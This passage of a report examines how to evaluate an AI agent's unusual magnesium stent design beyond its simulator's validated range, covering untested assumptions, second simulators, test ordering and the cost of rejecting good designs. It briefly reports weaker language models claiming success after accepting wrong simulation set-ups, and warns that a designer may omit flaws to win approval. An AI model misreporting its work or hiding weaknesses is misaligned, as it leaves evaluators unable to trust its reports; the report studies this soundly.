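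Starostina and colleagues report no physical test of the stent. They do report results from a more detailed simulator, which includes crimping and damage to the metal, for an earlier design by the agent that scored 25% lower. After the full sequence, the earlier design's crown strain was 14% lower than the original's, and the damage at its worst spot was 63% lower. The agent had never seen this simulator, so it couldn't have exploited the simulator's errors. However, nobody ran the final design in this simulator.

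The next table gives this report's applicability analysis of the final stent design. Only the modelling choices in the first column come from Starostina and colleagues. The analysis considers whether to use the stent in patients, although nobody has proposed doing so. The researchers present the design as a test of what an AI agent can do.

| Assumption in the simulation | In use | Could it change the answer? | Evidence that would settle it |
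|---|---|---|---|
| Material: one tensile test, with the same behaviour in tension and compression | Bending stretches one side of a crown and squeezes the other | Yes, because magnesium alloys behave differently in the two | Compression and bending tests on metal from the actual tube |
| Loading: the stent expands from its as-cut shape | Crimping first bends the crowns the opposite way | Yes, because metal bent back and forth accumulates damage | A run of the final design in the detailed simulator, then crimping and expanding real samples |
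| Contact: a rigid cylinder pushes evenly outwards, with no vessel | A folded balloon opens unevenly and the vessel pushes back | Probably, because some crowns may open further than others | Expanding samples with a real balloon inside a flexible tube |
| Fatigue: the simulation ends after one expansion | The heart beats about 37 million times a year while the magnesium dissolves | Yes, and the simulation gives no information about it | Repeated loading of samples in a fluid that corrodes them as blood would |
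| Supports: three fixed points stop the stent from sliding | No such points exist | Probably not, since moving them changed the original's score by only 1.4% | Rerunning the final design with the points moved |
| Manufacture: the stent has exactly the intended shape | Cutting and polishing leave small errors | Yes, for the vessel width, which clears its limit by only 0.003 mm | Measuring finished samples |

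The tensile data cover the redesigned stent's strains better than the original's. The data end at a strain of 0.177. A few small regions of the original stent exceeded that, reaching up to 0.186, but the redesign's highest strain was 0.114. Optimisation moved the design further inside the material data because the score rewarded low strain, and an evaluator who looked only at the unusual shape would have missed this.

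The fatigue row is the most serious for a patient. The agent moved metal from the shoulders of most crowns to their tips. That spreads the bending, but a thinner shoulder may dissolve through sooner, and the score doesn't include corrosion.

The wording of the question also matters, because the detailed simulator supports the claim that the earlier redesign is less damaged than the original, but not the claim that it is undamaged. In both designs, tiny voids at the worst spot began to join up well before the stent reached its full diameter of about 23 mm, at 15.2 mm in the original and 16.1 mm in the redesign. By full expansion, voids had begun to join in a larger share of the redesign's metal (8.6%) than of the original's (7.0%). Asking only whether the redesign was better than the original would have produced a misleading yes. These runs used a different magnesium alloy, one known to accumulate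 damage quickly, so the alloy in the main study might do better.

### Margins, second simulators and tests

When an evaluator finds a weak assumption, the easiest response is usually to demand a larger safety margin. NASA describes a "model uncertainty factor", an adjustment to a simulator's results based on past experience rather than data. Such a factor makes sense if the evaluator can put a limit on the error. Outside the validated domain, past experience may be a poor guide to the error, as the Columbia engineers found. A margin can also be applied to the wrong quantity. The thin steel rod described earlier buckles at about 1% of the stress that steel can bear, so it could buckle even after passing a stress check with a safety factor of 50.

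A second simulator helps if it makes different assumptions about the weak point. The detailed stent simulator did, and it revealed two problems that the first one could not have shown. The redesigned stent needed about 16% more force to crimp, and the tips of facing crowns touched when it was fully crimped. The alloy changed along with the physics, so either could explain the smaller gain (14% instead of 25%). The detailed simulator also took 17 to 39 hours per design, which is practical for one finalist but not for every candidate. Both simulators stop after deployment, so their agreement is not evidence about fatigue.

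Testing components is a cheap way to get physical evidence. An engineer could cut a single crown from the tube, squeeze it shut and pull it open while watching for cracks. This would test the material and the reversed bending together, without a whole stent or a balloon. It wouldn't reveal that facing crowns touch, because a single crown has no neighbour. It makes sense to test parts first, and the whole device only if the parts survive.

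A test's result should depend on the doubtful assumption, whatever the size of the test. Expanding a real stent without crimping it first would be a fair check of the simulation as the researchers ran it, but a good result would leave the effect of crimping as uncertain as before. Nuclear engineers can calculate this kind of relevance and design experiments to maximise it. In most other fields, the evaluator has to ask what results to expect if the assumption is right and if it's wrong, and whether the test could distinguish them.

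Cost also affects which test should come first. Suppose a crimping test costs 1 unit and has a 10% chance of ruling the design out, while a fatigue test costs 5 units and has a 30% chance. If the chances are independent and testing stops at the first failure, the average cost is 1 + 0.9 × 5 = 5.5 units with the crimping test first and 5 + 0.7 × 1 = 5.7 units with the fatigue test first. The crimping test should therefore go first, even though it is less likely to rule the design out. In general, the evaluator should divide each test's cost by its chance of ruling the design out and start with the lowest result.

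### The cost of rejecting good designs

Rejection looks safe because the failures it prevents are easy to imagine, while nobody sees the good designs it discards. A simple calculation puts both on the same scale. Let *p* be the chance that the design works, *V* its value if it does, *L* the loss if someone uses it and it fails, and *c* the cost of a test that always gives the right answer. The average results are

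*accept: pV − (1 − p)L*

*test first: pV − c*

*reject: 0*

The table uses a value of 10 and a test cost of 1.

| Chance that it works | Loss if it fails | Accept | Test first | Reject |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 2 | 7.6 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 80% | 50 | −2.0 | 7.0 | 0 |
| 5% | 50 | −47.0 | −0.5 | 0 |

When a failure does little harm, the evaluator should build the design without testing it first. When a failure does a lot of harm, accepting the design untested is worse than rejecting it, but rejecting it yields 7 units less than testing it. Rejection is the best choice only in the last row, where the design is so unlikely to work that even testing it isn't worthwhile.

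Nobody knows *p* for a design outside the validated domain, but the evaluator often doesn't need a precise value. With a loss of 50, for example, testing is the best choice for any *p* between 10% and 98%. The range is narrower for real tests because they sometimes give wrong results, and some tests cost more than the design could ever be worth.

Rejecting every design outside the domain also stops the domain from growing, a drawback the formula doesn't include. The next design of the same kind will then be just as hard to judge. Even a failed test adds a measurement that designers can use to do better, as the robot builders did after watching videos of their failures.

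### Who lists the differences

All of this depends on a good list of differences, which an evaluator who doesn't understand the design may not be able to write. The evaluator can ask the designer for help, even when the designer is an AI that produces unusual designs. GPT-6 Astra, for example, had to give its reasons and predictions with every stent it submitted. Its designs set up to about 1,200 numbers, too many to review one by one, but most consisted of two or three crown shapes that take only 27 to 40 numbers to write down, which is few enough for an evaluator to examine.

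The agent also volunteered some limits of its own work. It noted that its results were "not a fracture, fatigue, or clinical validation", asked for simulations with a finer mesh and with the supports moved, and warned that the vessel width was only just within its limit. These comments match three rows of the table. It didn't mention crimping, the folded balloon or corrosion, but nobody had asked it to list what the simulation left out, so these omissions are weak evidence about what it could have found.

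Other results from the same study are reasons for caution. In one experiment, Starostina and colleagues restarted the agent partway through its run and secretly swapped the strain results between crowns. When the agent predicted which crowns would be most strained in its next designs, 14 of its 18 predictions were among the five crowns with the worst strain in the swapped results. Only one was among the five with the worst strain in the true results. The swapped results looked plausible, and a human engineer might have believed them too. But a designer that works from a simulator's output will tend to accept that output, and the evaluator needs someone to question it.

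In another experiment, the researchers gave the AI model the same numbers without saying that they described a stent. It moved a link away from one of the artificial supports, which avoided a flaw in the simulation but didn't improve the design. An AI assistant asked to list differences therefore needs a full description of the real device and how people will use it, not just the simulation files. The choice of model also matters. When language models had to set up their own simulation of a simple bar, weaker ones reported success after accepting set-ups that measured the wrong thing.

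AI systems can sometimes propose useful evidence. In the robot project, an AI agent asked for the bench test that showed a joint was less than a fifth as strong as in the simulator. But neither project measured how many of the important differences an AI system finds. Researchers could measure this by taking designs that failed for known reasons, hiding the outcome, and counting how often the AI system lists the real cause.

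Until then, the evaluator has to assume that any list is incomplete, but can use a second list to estimate roughly how many differences are missing. Suppose one reviewer lists 12 important differences and another, working separately, lists 10, with 8 on both lists. The second reviewer found two-thirds of the first reviewer's items. If she found the same share of all the important differences, her 10 items are two-thirds of about 15. The two lists together contain 14, so about one difference is probably still missing. Ecologists use the same method to estimate how many animals live in a lake from two catches.

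The estimate is reliable only to the extent that the reviewers are independent. If the second reviewer is another copy of the AI model that wrote the first list, it may name 10 of the same 12 items and nothing new. The calculation then gives a total of 12, which implies that nothing is missing, even if both copies overlooked corrosion. The same thing happens if the second reviewer reads the designer's list before writing her own.

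A designer can also leave something out because mentioning it would hurt the design's chances. An evaluator should therefore get at least one list from someone who didn't work on the design and gains nothing from its approval. That person doesn't have to understand why the stent has its shape. A corrosion chemist would ask what blood does to magnesium, and a doctor who implants stents would ask what happens when the balloon unfolds unevenly. For the bolted panels, the most valuable reviewer might have been the person who knew where the assembly would be installed.
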